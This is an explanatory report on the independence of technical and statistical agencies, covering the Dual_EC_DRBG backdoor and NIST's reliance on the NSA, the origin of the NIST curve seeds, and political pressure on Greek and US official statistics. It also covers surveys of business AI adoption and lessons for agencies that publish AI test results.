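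Computers use random numbers to make the secret keys that protect messages and payments. Most of these numbers come from a generator, a program that starts from a secret number called its state. At each step it calculates an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the outputs that follow, and so any keys the computer makes from them.

Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four generators in NIST's 2006 standard, uses an elliptic curve. This is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. Adding two points by a set rule gives another point on the curve, and adding r copies of a point Q gives a point written rQ. A computer can calculate rQ quickly even when r is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find r from Q and rQ.

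The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. If s is the secret state and x(...) means "the x-coordinate of", each step works as follows:

r = x(sP)

output = x(rQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(rP)

Someone who sees the output learns most of the x-coordinate of rQ. This should be harmless, because getting from rQ to r is the problem that nobody can solve. But suppose an attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ. The attacker can then skip r altogether and multiply the observed point by d:

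d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP

The x-coordinate of rP is the next state, so the attacker can predict everything that follows.

Ordinary numbers show the same pattern. If Q = 5 and d = 7, then P = dQ = 35. With r = 4, the output gives rQ = 20, and the next state comes from rP = 140. Multiplying 20 by d also gives 140. Anyone could find r here by dividing 20 by 5, but that division is infeasible on the curve, so only someone who knows d can get from the output to the next state.

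To recover the 16 missing bits, the attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities. About half match a point on the curve, which leaves some 32,000 candidates for the next state, and the attacker needs only a little more output to identify the right one. (Each x-coordinate belongs to two points, but both lead to the same next state.) Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft tried the attack on one of NIST's curves, replacing Q with a point for which they knew the secret number. They reported in their 2007 slides that 32 bytes of output were enough in every experiment (Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*).

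They could not attack the standard's own points, because they didn't know d. But whoever chose the points could easily have known d, by picking Q and d first and calculating P from them. The designer could have ruled this out by deriving the points from a published seed with a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can choose the result. The NSA supplied the points without any such evidence.

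### From the warnings to the withdrawal

The security company RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in its BSAFE software library in 2004, before NIST had released a draft, according to Niederhagen's timeline in *Dual EC*. NIST was then working on the generators with X9, a banking standards committee.

The fullest account of how NIST handled the warnings is in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by VCAT, the agency's outside advisory committee. Members of X9 learned in 2005 that the points could hide a trapdoor, a secret way to defeat the generator. Researchers showed early in 2006 that the generator's output was slightly biased. NIST could have fixed the bias by discarding more of each output, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said this wasn't necessary, and NIST accepted that.

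NIST added instructions for generating other points, but this was a weak safeguard because any product seeking NIST's validation had to include the original points. NIST told the reviewers that it had not changed more because it thought a trapdoor was unlikely and the Defense Department was already using the generator.

Shumow and Ferguson made the problem public in an informal talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They suggested discarding about half of each output block and generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator. The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the warning to a wider audience in an essay, where he wrote that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor" (Schneier, in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*). NIST left the generator in the standard for another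 six years.

In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influence technical standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. The revised version of June 2015 left the generator out. By then it was in more than 50 products that NIST had validated, although how many people relied on it is unclear.

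Nobody has published d, so the case against the NSA remains circumstantial, but it is strong. The agency had the opportunity and a programme for planting such weaknesses, and it had opposed the fix that would have closed the trapdoor.

### What the 2014 review found

NIST's director asked the advisory committee to examine how the agency wrote its cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts, including Ron Rivest of MIT and Edward Felten of Princeton, who each wrote a separate assessment.

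Felten concluded that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment" and had deferred extensively to the NSA. NIST's staff had concentrated on the other generators, which used the kind of cryptography they knew best. Elliptic curves were outside their expertise, so they largely left those to the NSA, which had far more specialists. One NIST employee told the reviewers that the staff had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise something that could have one. The second question is a good test for any agency that relies on a stronger partner, because staff can apply it without guessing at the partner's motives.

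The reviewers largely agreed on the remedy. VCAT recommended that NIST hire more technical staff, document its decisions, involve outside cryptographers and hold open competitions where appropriate. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to assess and reject it. A complete break would have deprived NIST of a source of advice that had strengthened earlier standards, including the first version of a widely used hash function. But the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key in the 1970s Data Encryption Standard, and Felten knew of no technical justification for this.

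The review accepted that NIST had acted in good faith. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen are harsher in *Dual EC* (2015), where they write of "NSA's control over NIST". NIST's deference to the NSA explains the reviewers' findings at least as well as control does, but the difference mattered little to users of the standard.

NIST also had a legal duty to consult the NSA. In 2014 the House of Representatives passed a bill that, as the digital rights group Access Now noted, would have removed this duty for encryption standards, but the Senate did not take it up. That summer, NIST told cryptographers it would build more of its own expertise, keep better records and rethink how it worked with the NSA.

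### The curves that were probably innocent

Dual_EC_DRBG also deepened an older suspicion about a set of elliptic curves that came from the NSA. NIST had adopted them in 2000 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. For each curve, a hash function had turned a published seed into part of the equation. Anyone could check that the seed produced the curve, but the NSA never explained where the seeds came from.

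Hashing prevents a designer from choosing a curve directly, but the designer can still try seed after seed until one gives a curve with a weakness that only the designer knows about. NIST told the 2014 reviewers that it couldn't say how many seeds the NSA had tried. Most specialists still trusted the curves because nobody had found a suitable weakness in years of looking. But Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA's conduct over Dual_EC_DRBG made the suspicion reasonable.

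The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds by hashing a joke about a pay rise for himself and a colleague. Amateur investigators looked for the phrase, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty. In October 2026 an AI model found that the seeds came from drand48, a standard random number function, which somebody had started with the time on a computer's clock (Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026)).

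Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing his own version of the procedure. For P-256, one of the main curves, the procedure starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and produces one candidate seed after another. The 1,842nd is the one NIST published.

The discovery leaves very little room for cheating. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have picked any of those seconds, and then any of the first 16 usable seeds that followed, it would have had about a billion choices, or roughly 2³⁰. The most detailed proposal for how the NSA might have rigged a curve needed around 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda allows for 16 seeds because the procedure yields roughly twice as many usable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why it skipped the others.

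So the suspicion was largely unfounded, but it lasted because the seeds were published with no record of how they were made, as were the points P and Q. For years outsiders had no good way to tell the honest case from the probably dishonest one. A short note in 1997 on how the seeds were made would have spared NIST much of the trouble.

### Competition as a safeguard

The reviewers recommended open competition, which NIST had already used to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2000 and a new hash function in 2012. Between those two competitions, Dual_EC_DRBG went through a committee instead. The reform was to use the open procedure for the largest replacement of cryptographic standards NIST had ever attempted.

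A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, so in 2016 NIST invited anyone in the world to propose methods that would resist such an attack. Entrants had to publish full specifications and working code and explain their design choices. NIST accepted 69 proposals into the first round. Cryptographers, including rival entrants, spent the following years trying to break them, while NIST held public conferences and published its reasons for keeping or dropping candidates. It chose four methods in July 2022 and issued the first three standards in August 2024.

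The public attacks exposed flaws in two methods that had survived years of expert scrutiny. In early 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, with a weekend of computing on a laptop. That summer two others broke SIKE, which NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST later opened another call for signature methods. In July 2026 researchers using Anthropic's Claude significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate in that call, before it was in use anywhere (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)).

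A competition reduces the need to trust NIST or the NSA but doesn't remove it, because NIST still picks the winners and consults the NSA. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered the competition, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the agency.

### Pressure from above and dependence on a partner

In 1953 the bureau had good evidence, but the commerce secretary disliked it. Outside scientists could defend the bureau because its result was sound and they knew who was trying to suppress it. In 2006 nobody threatened NIST's director. The agency had reached no independent judgement about Dual_EC_DRBG, so protection from political interference would have changed nothing. It needed specialists who could contradict the NSA, or a rule excluding any design whose security depended on the NSA's assurances.

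An agency that tests AI can have both problems at once. Its minister may want domestic companies to look good, while its staff depend on those companies for access to their models and advice on running them. The NSA is also a partner again, with a role in the government's AI testing in 2026. Cryptographers could attack Rainbow because its design was public. Open competition is harder to use in AI testing because developers keep their most capable models closed and evaluators have to keep their best test questions secret.

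## Political pressure on official statistics in Greece and the United States

Voters and investors judge governments by unemployment, inflation and debt, which gives ministers a motive to interfere with the figures. Statistics offices often have protections against this, including fixed terms for their heads and set publication dates. Testing laboratories mostly lack such rules. When the US commerce secretary dismissed Allen Astin in 1953 over the battery additive AD-X2, Astin had no fixed term, and his bureau had no set date for publishing its battery results.

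The UN Statistical Commission adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under these principles, statisticians choose their methods on professional grounds, explain them publicly, give everyone equal access to the results and may object when somebody misuses a figure. The principles aren't binding. Europe has a more specific Code of Practice, whose Principle 1.4 gives the heads of statistics offices "sole responsibility" for methods and for the content and timing of releases. National laws and directives add practical rules:

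- Fixed terms: the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) serves four years, though the president can end the term early.
- Release calendars: offices announce publication dates months ahead, so a government that wants to hold back a bad figure has to miss a date that everyone knows.
- Limits on early access: the president's economic advisers see the US jobs report the afternoon before, and officials may not comment until after its release. Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers its figures a day early in 2017.
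- Published methods and revisions: offices explain changes of method in advance and correct their estimates on a known schedule.

In June 2018 President Trump heard the jobs figures the night before their release. An hour before they came out, he tweeted that he was looking forward to them, and traders took this as a hint of good news. He faced no penalty, but the lapse was obvious because the release time was fixed.

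### Greece's 2009 deficit

EU governments report their deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and are supposed to keep them below 3% of GDP. Until 2010 the Greek statistics office belonged to the finance ministry. In spring 2009 Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7% for the year. A new government raised the figure to about 12.5% that October. In January 2010 the European Commission reported that Greek officials had supplied wrong data, partly because of political pressure. By April the estimate had risen to 13.6%, and Eurostat warned that it might rise again.

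Parliament replaced the office with an independent one, ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), became its president on 2 August 2010. On 10 November he sent Eurostat a revised deficit of 15.4% of GDP, or about €36 billion. Eurostat published it within days and lifted its reservations about the Greek data.

Part of the increase came from ELSTAT counting several loss-making state-owned companies, including the railways, as part of the government. The EU's accounting rules at the time required this when a company's sales covered less than half of its costs. For example, a railway that spent €1 billion and earned €300 million in fares would count as part of the government, and any of its loss that the budget hadn't already covered would be added to the government's deficit.

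Of the 11.7 percentage points of correction to Greece's deficit figure, 9.9 came before Georgiou took office. His revision added the last 1.8, though he often gets the credit for revealing the true deficit, for instance in bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026). Greece agreed its first bailout in May 2010, three months before he arrived. This weakens the accusation by Zoe Georganta, a former member of ELSTAT's board, that he worked with Eurostat to misrepresent the deficit and so ease decisions on the bailout, as Greek Reporter recounts. His accusers could still argue that a higher deficit justified harsher terms later, but ELSTAT's figure for 2009 has stayed at around 15% under his successors.

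### Fifteen years in the Greek courts

Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Georgiou in September 2011, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case*. The most serious charge, complicity against the state, concerned the figures themselves. Judges cleared him of it in 2015 and again in May 2017, but the Supreme Court annulled both decisions. The American Statistical Association (2018) called the second annulment an injustice. A council of appeal judges cleared him for the third time in February 2019, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021).

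A separate case concerned procedure. Georgiou had sent the 2009 figures to Eurostat without showing them to the seven-member board that ELSTAT then had. He faced three charges of breach of duty: keeping his IMF post at first, failing to convene the board for most of a year, and releasing the figures without its consent. An Athens court acquitted him of all three in December 2016, but in August 2017 an appeal court convicted him of the third and gave him a two-year suspended sentence, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *CASE OF GEORGIOU v. GREECE* (2023). His lawyer called the result a victory and, in an AP report carried by Courthouse News, compared it to facing trial over a fatal car crash and being convicted of not renewing a driving licence.

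The conviction depended on whom the law meant by "ELSTAT". Greek law at the time gave ELSTAT the task of compiling and publishing official statistics, and the appeal court took this to mean the board. It said that Georgiou had made himself "a quasi-one-person executive organ". The worry about one person's power was reasonable in a country whose deficit figures had recently been so wrong, but a board that votes on the deficit figure could vote to understate it. Georgiou relied on Principle 1.4 of a European code, and its wording plainly favours him. His case was weaker because the Greek statute itself was ambiguous.

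Georgiou asked Greece's highest court to refer the meaning of Principle 1.4 to the EU's Court of Justice. The Greek court rejected his appeal in June 2018 without mentioning the request. He then went to the European Court of Human Rights, seeking a new hearing but no money. In March 2023 it unanimously found that this omission had violated his right to a fair trial, and said that Greece should reopen the case if he asked. It didn't rule on whether he had needed the board's consent.

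The Greek government challenged the ruling in June 2023 and withdrew the challenge in July, according to Amstat News (2023). In May of that year the Supreme Court had also annulled a judgement against Andreas Georgiou for "simple slander", the Greek offence of damaging someone's reputation with true statements. By August 2025 the court had agreed to reopen the breach-of-duty case, a decision the International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) welcomed. A deputy prosecutor proposed annulling the conviction that September, the economist Miranda Xafa wrote in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025). The Supreme Court annulled it a year later, fifteen years after the criminal investigation began, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported on 14 September 2026.

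### How late replies change a jobs figure

On 1 August 2025 the BLS reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for the two months before.

| Month | Jobs added, earlier estimate | Jobs added, estimate of 1 August 2025 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 144,000 | 19,000 | −125,000 |
| June 2025 | 147,000 | 14,000 | −133,000 |

Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the report, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026).

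The figures come from a monthly survey of about 121,000 businesses and public bodies. The BLS asks each one how many people it paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and usually publishes a first estimate about three weeks later. By then roughly 60 to 70% of the sample has replied. The BLS calculates how much employment grew among employers that reported in both the current and the previous month, and applies that rate to the previous month's total. It repeats the calculation one month later and again a month after that, when more than 90% have replied.

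Suppose total employment was 160 million last month. Employers with two-thirds of the sample's jobs reply on time, and their employment has grown by 0.1%. The first estimate is therefore

160,000,000 × 0.001 = 160,000 new jobs.

The remaining third reply late, and their employment has shrunk by 0.1%. Overall growth is then (2/3 × 0.1%) − (1/3 × 0.1%), or about 0.033%, which is 53,000 jobs. Job growth is therefore revised down by 107,000, although nobody made a mistake and the estimate of total employment changed by less than 0.1%.

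Revisions can be large because the monthly change in jobs is a small difference between two very large numbers. The two downward revisions of August 2025 total 258,000 jobs, about 0.16% of total employment. They were still unusual, since the first and third estimates typically differ by around 50,000. The bureau revises its estimates as late replies arrive and as it recalculates its seasonal adjustment each month. The adjustment matters a good deal in June, when schools let staff go for the summer, and public schools accounted for much of the revision.

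A large revision doesn't rule out tampering, but the accusation fits the facts badly. The first estimates for May and June were too high and made Trump's government look better, which an official trying to hurt it would be unlikely to do. Career staff compile the figures, and former commissioners appointed by presidents of both parties have said that the commissioner sees them only when they are finished. Big revisions also continued after McEntarfer left. The jobs report of 7 August 2026 contained the largest downward revisions since those that led to her firing, and the BLS had reported job losses in several months in between, as Mutikani notes.

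### What the critics got right

The critics had better arguments about quality. The survey's response rate, counting employers that refuse to join as non-respondents, fell from about 60% before the pandemic to below 45% in 2025. A low response rate does no harm if the employers that reply resemble the rest, but this becomes harder to confirm as the rate falls.

New firms are a second problem, because a sample drawn months ago can't contain them. The BLS assumes that jobs at new firms roughly offset jobs lost at firms that close, and uses a statistical model to estimate the difference. Once a year it checks the total against unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all employees. In September 2025 this check suggested that the survey had overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6%. Spread over twelve months, that is about 76,000 jobs a month, more than many reported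 monthly gains. The previous year's check had also found a large overstatement. Two large errors in the same direction point to a flaw in the method, which the bureau exposed by publishing its own checks.

E.J. Antoni, Trump's first choice to succeed McEntarfer, had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report until the BLS fixed its problems. A suspension would have removed an imperfect early estimate without improving the later ones. Trump withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it.

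William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy, ran the bureau until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Matsumoto is an inflation expert who joined the BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House when Trump chose him. He promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that the bureau would announce it in advance with the supporting research. Former commissioner Erica Groshen told Mutikani that she was "much less worried" about him than about the first nominee.

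The agency he took over was weaker than it had been under McEntarfer's predecessors. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after mass layoffs and resignations across the government. In 2025 the BLS had reduced its consumer price sample and dropped about 350 producer price indexes because it lacked resources. A 43-day government shutdown that year left October without an unemployment rate for the first time in the bureau's history. The administration had already disbanded the outside boards that advised the BLS and the Commerce Department on economic data. In August 2026 the administration was moving an estimated 50,000 federal employees into a category with weaker job protection, and Groshen feared that statisticians would be included.

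### The figures lasted better than the careers

Formal rules protected neither Georgiou from prosecution nor McEntarfer from dismissal, but the official figures stood. No Greek government replaced the 15.4% deficit figure with a more convenient one, largely because Eurostat had accepted it and would have had to accept any replacement. The BLS kept publishing weak jobs figures under an acting head whom the president could also have removed.

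Trump announced the dismissal himself, so the rules did not expose the interference. They helped afterwards, because outsiders could compare each new report with a known method and schedule and see that nothing had changed. They were much less useful against slow damage. Shrinking the price sample or leaving a senior post empty breaks no rule, and no one can count the unwelcome revisions that a future commissioner might delay after seeing what happened to McEntarfer.

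An agency that publishes AI test results could adopt many of these rules, though some would need changing.

| Rule in official statistics | Use for AI test results |
|---|---|
| Release dates set in advance | Yes, for example a fixed number of days after a model goes on sale |
| Head decides what to publish and when | Yes, if the law says so |
| Published methods | Scoring rules, settings and uncertainty, but not dangerous or secret questions |
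| Scheduled revisions | Yes, when testers find a grading error or a better prompt |
| Limits on early access | Partly, because the developer needs time to fix a vulnerability |
| Anonymity for those who supply data | No |

When NIST's AI testing centre stopped publishing for a time in 2026, a release calendar would have let outsiders count the missed dates. The right to publish is harder to secure. Employers answer the BLS in confidence, and the bureau withholds any figure that would reveal a single firm's reply. But a model's test result is always about a single firm, so the agency needs either the developer's agreement beforehand, as in NIST's face recognition tests, or a law that lets it publish without that agreement.

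Some details are also too dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain instructions for making one, and criminals could use a working method of getting round a model's safeguards until the developer blocks it. The agency can still publish the model version, the number of tasks, and the score with its uncertainty. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the withheld material and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion. The National Academy of Sciences did something similar for the battery tests in 1953, when its committee published a verdict on data that the public did not see in full until 2015.

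## How statistics offices measure the use of AI

Statistics offices that publish jobs and price figures now also ask businesses whether they use AI. Estimates of AI use vary widely. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three US estimates from the end of 2025: 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the workforce had an employer that had adopted AI. All three could be roughly right, because they measure different things.

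### Four official surveys

The largest survey is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every year the bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels. It sends the questionnaire to one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business gets it once every 12 weeks, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Answering is voluntary, and in late 2025 about 20,000 businesses responded to each questionnaire.

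Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys a sample of roughly 39,000 businesses every two weeks and includes AI questions in some rounds. The ONS counts a business as an AI user if it reports using at least one AI technology. Eurostat coordinates a yearly survey of around 150,000 enterprises in 32 countries. Respondents report whether they use any of eight listed technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, for any purpose. Statistics Canada surveys tens of thousands of businesses every quarter.

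| Office | Latest result | Businesses covered | Use that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | 25.0%, two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Employers of all sizes | Any business function, last two weeks |
| ONS | About 35%, June 2026 | 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology, currently |
| Eurostat | 20%, 2025 | 10 or more employees | Any of eight technologies, currently |
| Statistics Canada | 19.2%, second quarter of 2026 | Employers of all sizes | Producing goods or delivering services, last 12 months |

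The table is unsuitable for ranking countries. In spring 2026 the Canadian and American figures were within a point of each other, but the Canadian question covered a narrower range of purposes and a much longer period. A bakery that tried an AI tool for its recipes the previous summer would count as a user in Canada but not in the United States.

Each series is more informative about its own country. According to ONS, only around 12% of British firms with 10 or more staff used AI in September 2023. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) reported that the share of Canadian businesses using AI was 6.1% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025, and Statistics Canada (2026) later found 19.2%. Large firms are much more likely to use AI in each country. In Britain, 49% of businesses with at least 250 employees used it in June 2026, compared with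 28% of those with fewer than ten.

These series are fragile, though. ONS labels its survey "official statistics in development" and, in *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), advises caution in using the data. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) described the release that followed as the last from Canada's business survey. In that release, 52.7% of businesses had no plans to use AI.

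### What a change of wording did to the American series

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The bureau chose that phrase to capture substantial uses of AI and leave out simple tasks like drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In November 2025, it replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions".

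The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% because the new question counted many American businesses that were already using AI in marketing, accounts or hiring. They had correctly answered no to the old question, which asked about use in production. European data suggest how much that question could miss. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production and 35% use it in marketing and sales.

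The new wording raised reported AI use by very different proportions in different industries, so multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 would not give a reliable continuous series. In Allen's figures, the rate rose by 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. A single correction factor would therefore overstate past AI use in professional services and understate it in manufacturing.

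A Census economist opposed changing the question because the Bureau could no longer follow the trend from 2023, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp, a payments company, supported the new question. Both had a point, because the old series measured something too narrow to be of much use but was the only consistent record of how adoption began.

Statisticians can often avoid that choice by running both versions for a while, much as they link an old price basket to a new one. If the bureau gave each version to a random half of its roughly 20,000 respondents, the sampling error on a 10% rate would be about ±0.6 percentage points, somewhat more after weighting. A few rounds would show how much the change in wording affected the measured rate in each large industry. Without an overlap, analysts have to compare the last result from the old version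 with the first from the new one, and here the government shutdown had also put a six-week gap between them.

The difference in wording doesn't fully explain the gap between American and European rates. Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed predicted that 34% of American firms would report using AI for any purpose. They based this on the share of American firms using AI in production, about 7% in early 2025, and the relationship between the two measures in Europe. When the American survey asked the new question, half the predicted share reported using AI. The economists suspect that part of the reason is Eurostat's list of technologies, which can remind people of software they don't think of as AI. The American survey asks a single question with a few examples, so respondents have to decide more for themselves what counts.

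The second change followed an order by President Trump in September 2026 that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). From 19 October the survey asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also gave different examples, including "virtual SI agents for customer service" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Statisticians are supposed to choose their own methods, but a presidential order changed this question. The bureau did disclose this on its website.

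So far the change of term seems to have done little damage. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Census figures, lists a rate of 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. Use had been growing by about half a point per survey since July, so both results were less than a point below the trend, and sampling error alone could account for that. The share of businesses that didn't know whether they used AI is less reassuring. It was 10 to 11% of respondents in late 2025 and 13.9% after the change, although International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) cautions that nobody has established a link.

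### Firms, jobs and workers

Weighting can change a result even more than wording. An economy might have 95 firms with 10 staff each and 5 firms with 1,000 each. If five of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 9% when every firm counts equally and about 68% when firms are weighted by staff.

Share of firms: (5 + 4) / (95 + 5) = 9%

Share of employment: (5 × 10 + 4 × 1,000) / (95 × 10 + 5 × 1,000) = 4,050 / 5,950 = 68%

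A newspaper could correctly report that AI use is rare or that most people work somewhere that uses it. The second report wouldn't mean that most people use AI themselves. If 30% of the staff at the nine firms use AI, a survey of workers would find a rate of about 20%.

Real economies have the same imbalance. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but have 56% of the jobs. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms and found that fewer than 6% used any of five AI technologies, or just over 18% when weighted by employment. For the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by economists working with the Census survey, puts AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment.

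Weighting by employment explains less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. The 78% estimate is from an Atlanta Fed survey that is weighted by employment and has a much larger share of big firms in its sample. When the Census economists weighted their own survey by employment, its rate rose by only 14 of the 60 points. The rest of the gap must come mostly from differences in the questions and in who answers them, although Allen thinks that most of the gap probably comes from the sampling and the unit of analysis.

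The Atlanta Fed's question lists seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and "data processing using machine learning", so a warehouse company that uses robotic arms but no chatbot could answer yes. The survey's employment-weighted figure for large language models alone was 54%.

The Atlanta survey also goes to senior executives, who have a better view of the whole firm than the person who answers the Census Bureau's emailed survey. But executives may feel pressure to report AI use. Staff have a different view again, because some use chatbots without telling anyone. Even within the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers at 23% of firms used it for their tasks.

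Private surveys mostly produce high estimates of AI use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Payment records show whether a company pays for an AI subscription, so they don't depend on what respondents understand by AI. In Ramp's data, around 44% of American businesses were paying for AI tools in autumn 2025, when the Census rate was 10% under the old wording. But the data cover only Ramp's customers, who include many technology start-ups, so the figure is very likely too high for the country. It could also be too low for those customers, because the data miss free chatbots and AI features bundled into other software.

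The Census survey is the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, as Allen also concludes, but a survey of workers is better for estimating how many people work with AI.

### The people who don't answer

The Census Bureau twice added a longer set of AI questions and put them to its whole sample. About 16% of businesses responded in the winter of 2023–24. *Microstructure*, by Bonney and colleagues, reports that around 10%, or 117,000 businesses, responded two years later.

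With so many answers the sampling error on an 18% rate is tiny, roughly ±0.2 points before weighting. The silent 90% are a much bigger source of doubt. If 18% of the businesses that replied used AI, and 28% of those that didn't reply used it, the true rate would be

0.10 × 18% + 0.90 × 28% = 27%.

The error could equally run the other way, since businesses that answer an online questionnaire may be keener on software than the rest.

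The bureau corrects for businesses that don't reply by giving more weight to those that do. It groups businesses by state, industry and size. If only 100 of the 1,000 businesses sampled in a group reply, each counts for ten, which assumes the other 900 are like them. But the top size class for this purpose is "20 or more" employees, so a restaurant with 25 staff is grouped with an office of several thousand. In October 2026, average AI use over the previous six surveys was 24% among firms with 20 to 49 employees and 41% among those with at least 250. If the larger firms reply less often, the weighting won't fully make up for their missing replies.

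A low response rate can make a survey's estimates unreliable, as happened with Britain's Labour Force Survey, the household survey behind the country's unemployment rate. Close to half of the households that ONS approached took part in the early 2010s, but only 17.3% did in the three months to September 2023. That October, ONS withdrew the survey's estimates because it no longer trusted them, and temporarily replaced them with figures based on payroll tax records and benefit claims. When the survey returned in February 2024 with updated population weights, it put unemployment for the previous autumn at 3.9%, compared with 4.2% in the temporary figures.

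ONS hired more interviewers and enlarged the sample, but doubts about the survey remained. In November 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated that the survey was missing about 930,000 workers. The Bank of England, which considers the labour market when setting interest rates, complained publicly about the data.

Researchers studying AI's effect on jobs want to follow employment in particular occupations, such as junior programmers or call-centre staff, preferably by age. British payroll tax records cover nearly all employees but don't include their occupation. The Labour Force Survey records occupation, but its sample has shrunk, and dividing it by occupation and age leaves few people in each group. A fall in employment among young programmers would have to be large to be distinguishable from noise.

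### What the surveys can say about jobs

The Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had changed their total employment over the previous six months, and they reported very little effect. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the two rounds of answers.

| Effect of AI on employment | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

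Similarly, Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

These answers are good evidence against the claim that most firms were already dismissing staff because of AI in early 2026. They are weaker evidence about the number of jobs, because a decrease at a firm with 50,000 staff counts the same as one at a firm with five. A translation agency that loses its customers to a chatbot may also truthfully report that its own use of AI did not reduce its staff. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more of their functions were more likely to report decreases, but this correlation doesn't show that AI caused the decreases.

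A company where one manager tidies up a letter with AI and a company that runs its customer service on AI would also both answer yes. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Some surveys now measure use in more detail. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers how often businesses use AI, what share of their staff use it and how much they spend on it.

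Governments need such figures to make policy on training, competition or small firms. The figures show where AI is spreading, which can help a minister decide who should get help. They don't measure what a model can do. For example, a quarter of American businesses might use AI in a given fortnight whether or not the newest model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### How the offices test their own algorithms

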